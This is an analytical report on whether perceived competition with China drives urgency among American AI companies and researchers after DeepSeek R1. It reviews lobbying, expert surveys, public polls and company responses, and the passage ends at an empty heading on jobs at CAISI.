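On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The advertisement linked to a letter about China's growing abilities, with a five-point plan for winning. It appeared six days before the stock market reacted to R1, but Wang had been making the case for years. He had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI.

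Transformer describes the advertisement as part of a longer campaign. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data, said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, warned that America's adversaries would own AI if America didn't, and won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. Before he gave R1 its Sputnik label, Andreessen had called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. In 2024 his firm funded a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

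The companies have defended these positions on grounds other than profit. Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and defense contractors say the armed forces need to adopt AI before an enemy does. Transformer is not neutral either, because its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that influenced Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses this in its article and criticises that network along with the others, which makes the article more credible on this point.

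A lobbyist whose goal stays the same has good reason to describe the gap in whatever way is most useful at the time. This may be why the requests in the table are so steady. The pattern is good evidence that talk of China persuades officials, but it doesn't show whether Huang or Altman worries about Chinese models. It is even weaker evidence about their employees, since most of a company's thousands of engineers had no part in writing its lobbying position and some presumably disagree with it.

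Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, cites the narrowing gap to argue for regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it isn't worth giving up lasting protections for a lead that disappears within months. Sacks thinks a short lead makes every month precious. Measuring the current gap can't settle their disagreement, because Abiri's argument works better if AI is an ordinary technology that spreads quickly than if it can improve itself fast enough to make a short lead permanent, as Amodei thinks possible.

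### How Chinese developers judged themselves

In January 2026, while Trump was claiming a wide US lead, several leading Chinese researchers made a similar point at a conference in Beijing. They put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One speaker thought even that estimate might be "highly optimistic".

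Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. They could spend much of it on research into the next generation of models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve existing customers. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. This was a guess, since he had no more access to them than other outsiders, but within weeks Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model, Mythos Preview.

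Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI before becoming chief AI scientist at Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years. He argued that China had gone from follower to leader in electric cars and other manufacturing and might do the same in AI, but that it would first need better chips and more basic research. He also thought Chinese researchers were very good at improving existing methods but lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to invent new ones.

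These speakers also had an interest in saying they were short of computing power, since that helps make the case for more of it, and modest claims may be prudent while Washington is deciding which chips to sell. They spoke six months before Kimi K3, so some may since have become more confident. But Lin's complaint supports Amodei's view that the supply of chips was holding China back. Huang could point out that, according to the same report, Beijing had urged some companies to pause purchases of the H200 and use Chinese chips instead.

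## Surveys of AI professionals

Engineers at AI companies rarely discuss China in public, but some have answered surveys. Researchers asked American AI professionals the most direct question about foreign threats in spring 2020, almost five years before R1. The answers are a useful baseline, but they can't show how anyone reacted to DeepSeek.

### The CSET survey of 2020

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program developing AI to recognise objects in images. Google decided not to renew its contract, and many commentators concluded that Silicon Valley would not work with the armed forces. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) tested that conclusion for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* The title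 quotes two survey respondents, one giving a reason to work for the Defense Department and one giving a reason not to.

The researchers used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six metropolitan areas with large AI workforces, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Only 160 (4%) replied, and many of them skipped some questions. Of the 140 who gave a general opinion of working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

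In an experiment within the survey, each participant read one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. Two were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, and two were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective. In each pair, one project was American only and the other involved allies. The fifth contract was for the department's office administration. Of the people who read about the American disaster-relief project, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% for the American headset project. Involving allies made no significant difference. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, and the 42% represents eight people, but the overall difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

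None of the five descriptions mentioned China or any other adversary. Showing half the participants an extra sentence about a foreign threat would have measured its effect directly. Instead, a separate question listed the threat among nine factors that might make people more willing to take a Defense Department AI grant or contract, and participants could choose as many as they liked.

Of the 133 people who answered, the largest number chose the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding for basic research only, and just over 40% chose defensive rather than offensive applications. Fewer chose "increased threat to the United States from foreign adversaries". Of the 53 people who already felt positive about defense work, 21 (40%) chose it, compared with 3 (9%) of the 33 who felt negative.

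With numbers this small, the difference of about 30 percentage points is uncertain. Its standard error is:

√(0.396 × 0.604 ÷ 53 + 0.091 × 0.909 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

The 95% interval for the difference (1.96 standard errors either side) is roughly 14 to 47 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true figure could be less than half the observed one.

The interval is also reliable only if the people who replied resemble the 96% who didn't. Aiken and colleagues found that removing defense and national security from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, and that respondents' cities and employer sizes were close to those of the people invited. These checks don't show whether respondents and nonrespondents had similar attitudes, which is why Aiken and colleagues called their results a first step.

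### Who responds to a threat

A foreign threat seems to strengthen the motivation of people who are already willing and hardly move those who object. The answers about other factors support this reading. In the negative group, 15 people (45%) said that administrative or other non-combat work would make them more willing, compared with 25% of the positive group. Only 3 people in the negative group chose the threat. The objectors therefore weren't simply refusing every option on the list, and an offer of non-combat work would probably have persuaded more of them than a warning about China.

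But some people may have felt positive about defense work because they already worried about foreign adversaries, and then chose the threat option because it matched that worry. In that case, fear did lead them to support defense work, but before the survey. A single survey can't distinguish this explanation from the first.

The comparison also leaves out 47 of the 133 people, most of them presumably neutral. These are the people whose decisions a threat might most easily change. Even if none of them chose the threat option, 24 of the 133 (18%) did. That is a minority, but it would be a lot of engineers if the same share held across the industry.

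When Aiken and colleagues asked people to give, in their own words, the best reason to do defense work, about 65% mentioned doing good, and the most common specific kind was doing good for the country. One person wrote of protecting the United States against "non-state and state threats". When people chose from a list of benefits instead, the most common choice was interesting problems, and just under half chose civic duty. Civic duty was the only benefit on which the positive and negative groups didn't differ significantly. Perhaps many objectors felt they owed their country something but didn't think a stronger adversary changed what they owed. But only 34 positive and 17 negative people answered, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

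Respondents showed little interest in the threat option even though they distrusted Beijing. Of eight actors that might develop AI in the public interest, they trusted the Chinese government least, and most didn't trust it at all. Only a minority trusted the American military. But people can distrust Beijing without believing that their own work would keep China from developing AI first.

The item's wording limits what it can show about AI rivalry in particular. It mentioned neither China nor AI, so respondents might have been thinking of Russian missiles or terrorism. It also covered only a growing threat, so it can't show whether their views would shift back if the threat shrank.

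Aiken and colleagues matched respondents' employers against federal records and found that 63% worked at a company that had held a Defense Department contract since 2015. Only 17% of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects. A government program that worked through contracts with existing companies could therefore put some engineers to work for the state without their having chosen it, whether or not they feared a rival.

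### Researchers' views of military work and China

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a more academic and international group, conducted a few months earlier, in September and October 2019. The survey went to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

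As in the CSET survey, researchers' views depended heavily on the type of work. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to build such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

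The 31% probably overstates how many would leave, because it combines resigning with threatening to resign, and both are easier to promise in a questionnaire than to do. In the roughly comparable case of Project Maven, thousands of Google employees signed the letter but only several resigned, according to Aiken and colleagues. Maven wasn't an autonomous weapon, and one could plausibly lead to more resignations, but perhaps still not from nearly a third of the staff.

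Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 (not important) to 3 (very important). Most scored around 2.5. "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" scored lowest by a wide margin. In a separate 2018 survey, the American public had considered it much more important.

| Group | Average importance of US–China competition |
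|---|---|
| American public | 2.52 |
| All machine-learning researchers | 1.77 |
| Researchers with a first degree from China | 2.26 |
| Researchers with a first degree from the United States | 1.90 |
| Researchers with a first degree from Europe | 1.59 |

The American-educated researchers did not differ significantly from the Chinese-educated ones. People who fear losing to China and people who fear the race itself could both have given this problem a high score, so the low average suggests that neither fear was common among researchers in 2019. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that some researchers thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. That may explain part of the result, but the public gave a much higher score to a similar question.

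Researchers working in the United States also trusted the American military much less than the public did, with average scores of 0.73 and 1.56 out of 3. A foreign threat is a weaker argument for defense work to someone who doesn't trust the people who would use the result. Among the researchers, 59% supported Google's decision to leave Maven and 9% opposed it.

Career preferences, as well as distrust, can keep AI researchers from working for government. CSET also surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities. Of these, 75% would consider an academic job and 68% a job at a large company, but only 31% would consider working for a government. Opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research were each extremely important to between 64% and 70% of the graduates, who rated government jobs below academic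 and private ones on all four.

Even if few researchers enter government, many could still be motivated by fear of a rival, because news that China had caught up would not make a government laboratory a better place to do research. International graduates may also have ruled out government because many sensitive posts are closed to foreigners. This survey's response rate was 11%, which is low but higher than the 4% in CSET's survey on defense work.

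### Interviews and surveys since DeepSeek

The best source on researchers at the leading companies since R1 is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), though it concerns China only indirectly. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people, including seven current and four former researchers at frontier companies. The interviews were mainly about automating AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

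None of the listed questions concerned China's position or the size of America's lead. An optional question concerned an international treaty that would bar AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves. In 12 of the interviews, researchers said that a company might keep its best models to itself to avoid helping competitors. They seem to have meant mostly other AI companies. One start-up founder said the laboratories "need to and want to win against each other". This fits the possibility that engineers work long hours because of competition from other local companies.

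Field and colleagues didn't ask the researchers about China, and a person answering questions about automated research has no particular reason to bring up DeepSeek, so the answers don't show that the researchers were unworried about China. Six people worried about the concentration of power, including the possibility that the first company or country to automate AI research would gain a growing lead over everyone else, much as the dominance doctrine predicts.

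In the interviews, all the researchers then working at frontier companies said their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and most saw a fairly clear path to automating their own work. Academics were more sceptical, and some thought taking such scenarios seriously could damage a career. This suggests the company researchers see higher stakes in AI, so the same estimate of China's position should matter more to them, whether it makes them want faster development or an agreement.

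The 25 were divided on agreements. Some doubted that anyone could verify limits on automated research, and one company researcher called it "a nightmare". That objection to a deal with China applies whether China is three or eight months behind. A professor at a Chinese university said that Chinese AI companies cared mostly about applications and "just want to use AI to make some money". His view supports the critics who doubt that China is racing to AGI, but it is one person's impression.

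These 25 people were also not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as the "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already thought that AI might soon improve itself were probably more likely to take part.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 111 practitioners, most of whom had already chosen government service. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the American government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists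 broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

Of the respondents, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats that advanced AI poses to national security, and 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Yet according to the report's foreword, respondents leaned toward caution when balancing speed against safety, and would not prioritize highly autonomous general-purpose systems. This suggests that fear of a rival does not lead directly to a demand for speed. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

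The Institute for Security and Technology's summary of *AI and the Future of National Security* also reports that 72% of the officials and former officials surveyed were at least moderately concerned about an arms race over AI in nuclear command systems. The same share supported confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to make accidents and misreadings less likely. Respondents evidently thought they could fear an adversary and still want limits that the adversary would share.

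This resembles the reversal pattern, but the institute surveyed its respondents only once, so the survey can't show whether their views changed. They may have held these views for years. According to the foreword, the sample size was chosen to avoid bias in either direction, but a larger sample can't do that if people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. The 111 respondents also aren't a substitute for AI researchers, since many are officials, officers and policy specialists who don't train models.

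The institute collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. CAISI published its 8-month estimate on the second day, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day after the survey closed. If the institute surveyed the same people again now, it could compare their opinions before and after the biggest Chinese release since R1. In discussing China's progress, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues repeated the Stanford index's claim that the gap had shrunk from 17 points to about 3, but those figures come from incompatible measures. People who write about national security professionally can evidently base their view of the gap more on a badly reported statistic than on the evaluations.

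### What a repeat would need

None of these later studies reports asking AI professionals CSET's threat question again. Gallup has asked the public a related question about adversaries' weapons, but the public's answers don't show how AI professionals would respond.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is the study best designed to detect changes of mind. It reports on a panel that answers new questions every month and includes AI scientists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The panel started in summer 2025, after the DeepSeek shock, so it has no baseline from before R1. The published highlights of its April–May 2026 wave don't include a question about the gap between the United States and China, though an earlier wave covered security and geopolitics.

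The panel does show the same people changing their views of the stakes. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. A belief that the stakes are rising could keep urgency high even when China seems further behind. But the change was modest, and 74% of the whole panel stayed within one level of their first forecast.

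Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, came closer to asking about the gap, with a question on how frontier AI capabilities would be distributed in 2035. But their respondents were foreign-policy experts, and forecasts for 2035 are weak evidence of how far behind they think China is today.

Repeating the CSET question to detect a change in opinion would take a much larger effort than the original survey. If 30% of AI professionals would have chosen the threat option before a Chinese release and 40% afterwards, researchers would need about 350 answers in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard significance test. CSET got 133 answers from roughly 4,000 emails, so at the same response rate each survey would require more than 10,000 emails. With 133 answers each time, researchers would probably miss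 any change smaller than about 16 percentage points.

Asking the same people twice would require fewer answers, because lasting differences between individuals would no longer add noise to the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute already has 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both its first and eighth waves. It could add questions about the gap and about urgency to its monthly waves. Researchers would then have a baseline before the next big Chinese release or the next evaluation that put China further behind.

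## Polls and survey experiments with the public

Pollsters survey the American public about China and AI far more often than anyone surveys AI researchers. Some repeat the same question every year, so they have answers from before and after January 2025. A few have also varied the description of a rival in a question and compared the answers, which CSET didn't do in its 2020 survey. These polls are only indirect evidence about AI researchers, but they show how much a threat can shift opinion and how far the perceived gap between the US and China can be from the measured one.

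### Mentioning a rival

Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing autonomous weapons that use AI. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% supported American development of such weapons and 48% opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53% would support American development and 32% would oppose it. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25% in that case, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The Axios headline mentions China, but Gallup's own account refers only to other nations.

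The weapons and the government are the same in both questions and only the rival's behaviour differs, so the 14-point rise is good evidence that a rival's progress changes what some people say they want. It is weak evidence about how the size of a gap affects them, because in the question the rival either has the weapons or doesn't. The comparison also covers only a rival that moves ahead. To find out whether people's preferences track the rival's position or only ratchet upward, Gallup would have to ask what they would want if the other nations then fell behind.

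Most people already believed in the threat when they first answered. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Yet nearly half opposed the weapons at first, so the worry seems to have affected some people's answers only once the question mentioned it.

The effect may also depend on which answers people can choose. A poll by ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, included a middle option. In that poll, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons and another 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them, for a total of 70% in favour of at least research. A separate statement added that research would help "defend against enemies who might use them against us", and 71% agreed with it, so mentioning enemies made almost no difference. Some of the people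 who switched sides in Gallup's poll may have wanted research without deployment but had no way to say so.

The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) is the best test of this kind. The institute, which campaigns for a strong military, asked people whether putting more AI into military systems was a good idea. It asked again after telling them that, according to military experts, this could give the United States an advantage over China, and a third time after telling them about safeguards such as human oversight. It had asked the same three questions in November 2023.

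| Share who called it a good idea | November 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 20% | 27% |
| After the sentence about China | 29% | 38% |
| After the sentence about safeguards | 28% | 39% |

The sentence about China raised support by 9 points in 2023 and by 11 points in 2025, so its effect was about the same before and after DeepSeek's rise. The sentence about safeguards raised support just as much. Perhaps many people who are unsure about military AI will accept any sensible reason in its favour, including rivalry with China. This is uncertain, though, because people who read about safeguards had just read about China and may still have had it in mind.

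### Who Americans think is ahead

Four polls asked Americans which country leads in AI, and their results are hard to reconcile.

| Poll | Question | US | Equal | China | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan Institute, Oct–Nov 2025 | Which has superiority in AI | 30% | 33% | 29% | 8% |
| Napolitan, May 2026 | Which leads AI research and development | 32% | 17% | 33% | 18% |
| Public First, June 2026 | Which leads in AI capability and innovation | 51% | – | 24% | 25% |
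| Pew, June 2026 | Which is more advanced in developing AI | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June. The figures in the second row come from Napolitan News Service's *Mixed Views on Strength of U.S. Versus China* (2026), which polled 1,000 registered voters online. Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* gives the American results of that survey. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) also reported on it in June.

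Public First and Pew got nearly opposite results in the same month. Public First's published figures have no category for people who think the countries are level. Without that option, people have to pick a side or say they don't know, which can only add people to those answers, so its absence can't explain why a smaller share named China in Public First's poll than in Pew's. Timing is also an unlikely explanation, since Kimi K3 didn't appear until July.

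The wording probably matters more. "Innovation" may remind people of Silicon Valley, and "developing" of factories, robots and government plans. Napolitan polled only registered voters, and the firms recruit their respondents in different ways. Above all, many people have probably never thought about the question before a pollster asks it, so they answer based on whatever the wording suggests. These people hardly have a fixed belief about the gap that an evaluation could correct.

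News reports overstated the results. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* described a "clear majority" for China in 11 of the 15 countries. According to Wilkins's figures, only pluralities named China in Britain (44%) and Canada (40%), and many people were unsure.

Even so, the Pew result differs widely from every general evaluation of the models, which by June 2026 had put China anywhere from a few months to about eight months behind. Only 12% of Americans said that the United States was ahead. The Next Web wrote that the public's view "tracks a real narrowing", and some of it may, but China can narrow the gap and still be behind. The 36% may also have been judging something other than the best models. Pew asked about "developing" AI in general, and someone who has seen videos of Chinese robots could reasonably answer differently from someone who reads benchmark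 tables.

Using AI doesn't seem to do much to correct the belief that China is more advanced. In Pew's survey, 36% of chatbot users held that belief, the same share as among non-users. Users were less often unsure, so it is fairer to compare only the people who gave a view. Among them, half of users named China, compared with 59% of non-users.

### Before and after January 2025

The Reagan Institute had also asked its question about superiority in AI before DeepSeek became famous.

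| Date | US has superiority | About equal | China has superiority | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 26% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| November 2024 | 34% | 32% | 25% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 30% | 33% | 29% | 8% |

Between the last two surveys, the share of respondents naming the United States fell by 4 points and the share naming China rose by 4. About 1,250 people answered in 2025. If as many answered in 2024, chance alone could change the share naming the United States by up to about 3.7 points, so a rounded change of 4 is barely distinguishable from noise. The fall is also smaller than the 8-point rise in that share during 2024. The share naming China in 2025 returned to its level in 2023, when hardly any Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

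The other half of the sample rated American AI without a comparison to China. In both 2024 and 2025, 24% called it the best in the world. The news about DeepSeek in January 2025 may have shifted opinion temporarily without affecting these figures, because the institute did its interviews nine months later, after NIST had published its unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek.

Worry about China's AI changed even less. In June 2025, 78% of Americans were concerned that China would develop more advanced AI than America, including 48% who were extremely concerned. A year later the figures were 75% and 45%, according to the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). The 2026 figures come from only about 630 people, so the 3-point fall could be chance. Concern about China becoming the world's biggest economy fell by 4 points over the same year, which suggests that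 any real decline wasn't specific to AI. The nearest figure from before DeepSeek is from May 2024, when 82% were concerned and 48% extremely so, but that question was about Chinese AI development in general, not about China pulling ahead.

The constant concern in these polls is only weak evidence that urgency is fixed. If the average person's estimate of the gap hardly moved, concern that depended on that estimate would also have stayed constant. The polls mostly show that a year of revised estimates and dramatic headlines had little effect on the public as a whole, though individuals could still have changed their minds in both directions and cancelled one another out.

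### Who wants America to lead

In Pew's survey, 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% answered "extremely" or "very", compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

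Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%), but they cared less about America leading. Men were more likely than women to think America was ahead, and also more likely to think it should be. Both patterns are the opposite of what we would expect if fear of falling behind explained why people want America to lead.

| Group (Pew, June 2026) | US more advanced | China more advanced | US lead extremely or very important |
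|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 17% | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats | 9% | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 7% | 41% | 36% |

These comparisons between groups don't rule out that the perceived gap matters within each group. A Republican who decides that China has caught up may well care more than before. But something else clearly explains most of the difference between the parties, and it could be the perceived stakes. Carnegie Endowment's *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (2026) found that most Republicans thought their lives would get worse if China overtook the United States in power, while most Democrats did not. That poll was about power in general, but in the simple model of urgency, a person who sees smaller stakes feels less urgency whatever the gap.

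People may also follow their party's leaders. Trump calls AI a race, and if a Democratic president made the same speeches, the difference between the parties might shrink or even reverse. However, Republicans didn't adopt his view that the US is ahead. He said "We're leading China" on the day Pew published its results, as Seth and Quaggin reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, but only 17% of Republicans in the survey had agreed.

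Wanting to lead is also a weaker attitude than urgency, because people can say it without giving anything up. In another release from Gallup's 2025 polling, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported that 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In the Reagan Institute's June 2026 survey, 48% supported a trade deal that would ease limits on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earth minerals and purchases of farm goods. Of the same respondents, 75% were concerned about Chinese AI, so at least 23% must have been concerned and still supported the deal.

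*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) suggests that general attitudes predict public support for military AI better than views of a particular rival do. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkishness, meaning a general readiness to see military force as necessary. In Europe, distrust of Russia was associated with more support, which fits a threat-based explanation, but in the United States support was linked to trust in America itself.

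People who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive of military AI, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. That may be right, but the survey's questions about risk covered unemployment, manipulation of voters and loss of control, not foreign armies. Another explanation is that people who expect AI to be powerful might see both large risks and large military uses.

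### What carries over to researchers

Researchers differ from the public most obviously in their knowledge of AI, and one survey measured something similar, familiarity with AI. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 37% chose 10. Asked how concerned they were about China becoming the leader, 38% gave the highest rating. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, after adjustment for sex, age and education, but were no more worried than others about a Chinese lead.

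RAND takes this to mean that people who know AI want their country to benefit from a promising technology. If the pattern extended to professionals, researchers would be keen on American leadership without being especially afraid of China. But RAND asked people how familiar they were with products such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and someone who trains models has far more expertise than those questions measure. Experts and the public also differ widely on other questions about AI. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

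In Pew's survey, half of the people with a bachelor's degree thought US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 39% of those without one. Only 26% of people under 30 thought so, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. AI companies employ a lot of young graduates, whose education suggests they would care more about US leadership and whose age suggests they would care less. Both comparisons are weak evidence about young graduates who work in AI.

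Researchers should have a more accurate view of the gap than the public, since they can test Chinese models themselves and some use American models before release. They may learn little from news that surprises the public, and may change their minds because of a careful evaluation the public never hears about. They also have more at stake. A Gallup respondent who says America should build a weapon because a rival has one won't have to build it, but an engineer who agrees may have to choose between her current work and a defense project.

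## Careers and working practice after DeepSeek

Some engineers did face choices like that after January 2025, and their employers made larger ones. Acting on a belief takes more commitment than answering a survey, so what people do should be better evidence of urgency. But pay, visa rules and the number of open jobs also affect what people do, and these changed in the same months as estimates of China's position.

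### What the companies did

On the evening of 27 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek by name, posting that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reported. This promise to move faster because of a Chinese model is about the most direct evidence one could expect of a rival's influence.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept the promise. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that he meant the full o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. The full o3 came out on 16 April, eleven weeks after Altman's post, but we can't tell whether that was early without knowing OpenAI's original schedule. Altman also didn't sound frightened. When the question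 of DeepSeek copying OpenAI's models came up the week of his post, he said, "Whatever, that's fine."

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, a third was to find out what data it had used, and the fourth was to consider redesigning Llama, Meta's own model. One of Meta's infrastructure directors had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might beat the next version of Llama.

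These details came from unnamed employees, and Meta said it regularly evaluated all competing models. Assigning four teams to one competitor still seems more than routine. But Llama was then the best-known American open-weight model, and DeepSeek was giving away something that might be better, which was a commercial problem for Meta whatever country DeepSeek came from. On 24 January Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend up to $65 billion on AI projects that year, but the company could hardly have planned a budget of that size in the four days after R1's release.

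On 4 February, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons designed to hurt people or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (Fortune, 2025). It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven. In Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, two executives wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it, but they did not name China or DeepSeek. Google replaced the ban with a promise to follow international law and to check that a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

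The language about democracies plainly comes from the race narrative, and the timing, 15 days after R1, suggests a connection. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced defense partnerships in late 2024, so Google also had a commercial reason to want the ban gone, and a new president had just taken office. Google's engineers didn't make the decision, so it is weak evidence about them.

Later that month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sent a memo to the researchers working on Gemini, the company's main AI model. He recommended working 60 hours a week and coming to the office at least every weekday. "The final race to AGI is afoot," he wrote. The full text, published in The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*, mentions no rival company or country, though the memo could easily be read as a reaction to DeepSeek. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s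 AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, traced Brin's return to daily work to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2023 he was already coming in three or four times a week, so his own urgency predated R1 by about two years.

Brin's stated reason was more about the stakes than any particular competitor. He expected AGI to arrive "with takeoff, when the AI improves itself", so he wanted his researchers to concentrate on code. Someone who believes that has reason to hurry whether the nearest rival is in Hangzhou or San Francisco. He also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters". The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts something like this, since a close race tempts the leader to cut precautions, though Brin defended the change as trust in users. The memo doesn't show how long people actually worked. In it, he complained that a number of people worked less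 than 60 hours a week, and Google still officially required three days a week in the office.

Companies reacted at least as strongly to American rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in December 2025, a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3 (Fortune, 2025). The blog Penchan gives a second-hand account of another Brin memo, from April 2026, first reported by The Information. In it, he told DeepMind's engineers that Gemini trailed Anthropic's Claude at writing and revising code on its own, and that they urgently had to catch up. That same month, Stanford's index described the gap with China as "effectively closed".

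| Date | Conduct | Competitor named |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises earlier releases | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | Meta assigns four teams to study a rival's models | DeepSeek |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | None, only "global competition" |
| February 2025 | Brin recommends a 60-hour week | None |
| April 2026 | Brin tells engineers to catch up on coding | Anthropic |

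DeepSeek changed what some engineers worked on, at least for a while. But Altman and Meta were responding to a competing product, and their reported reactions can be explained without any fear of the Chinese state. Neither OpenAI nor Meta announced that it would slow down again when the evaluations of September 2025 put DeepSeek further behind. By then Google and Anthropic had given both companies other reasons to hurry, so this may not show that pressure from a rival persists after the rival falls behind.

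### Jobs at CAISI

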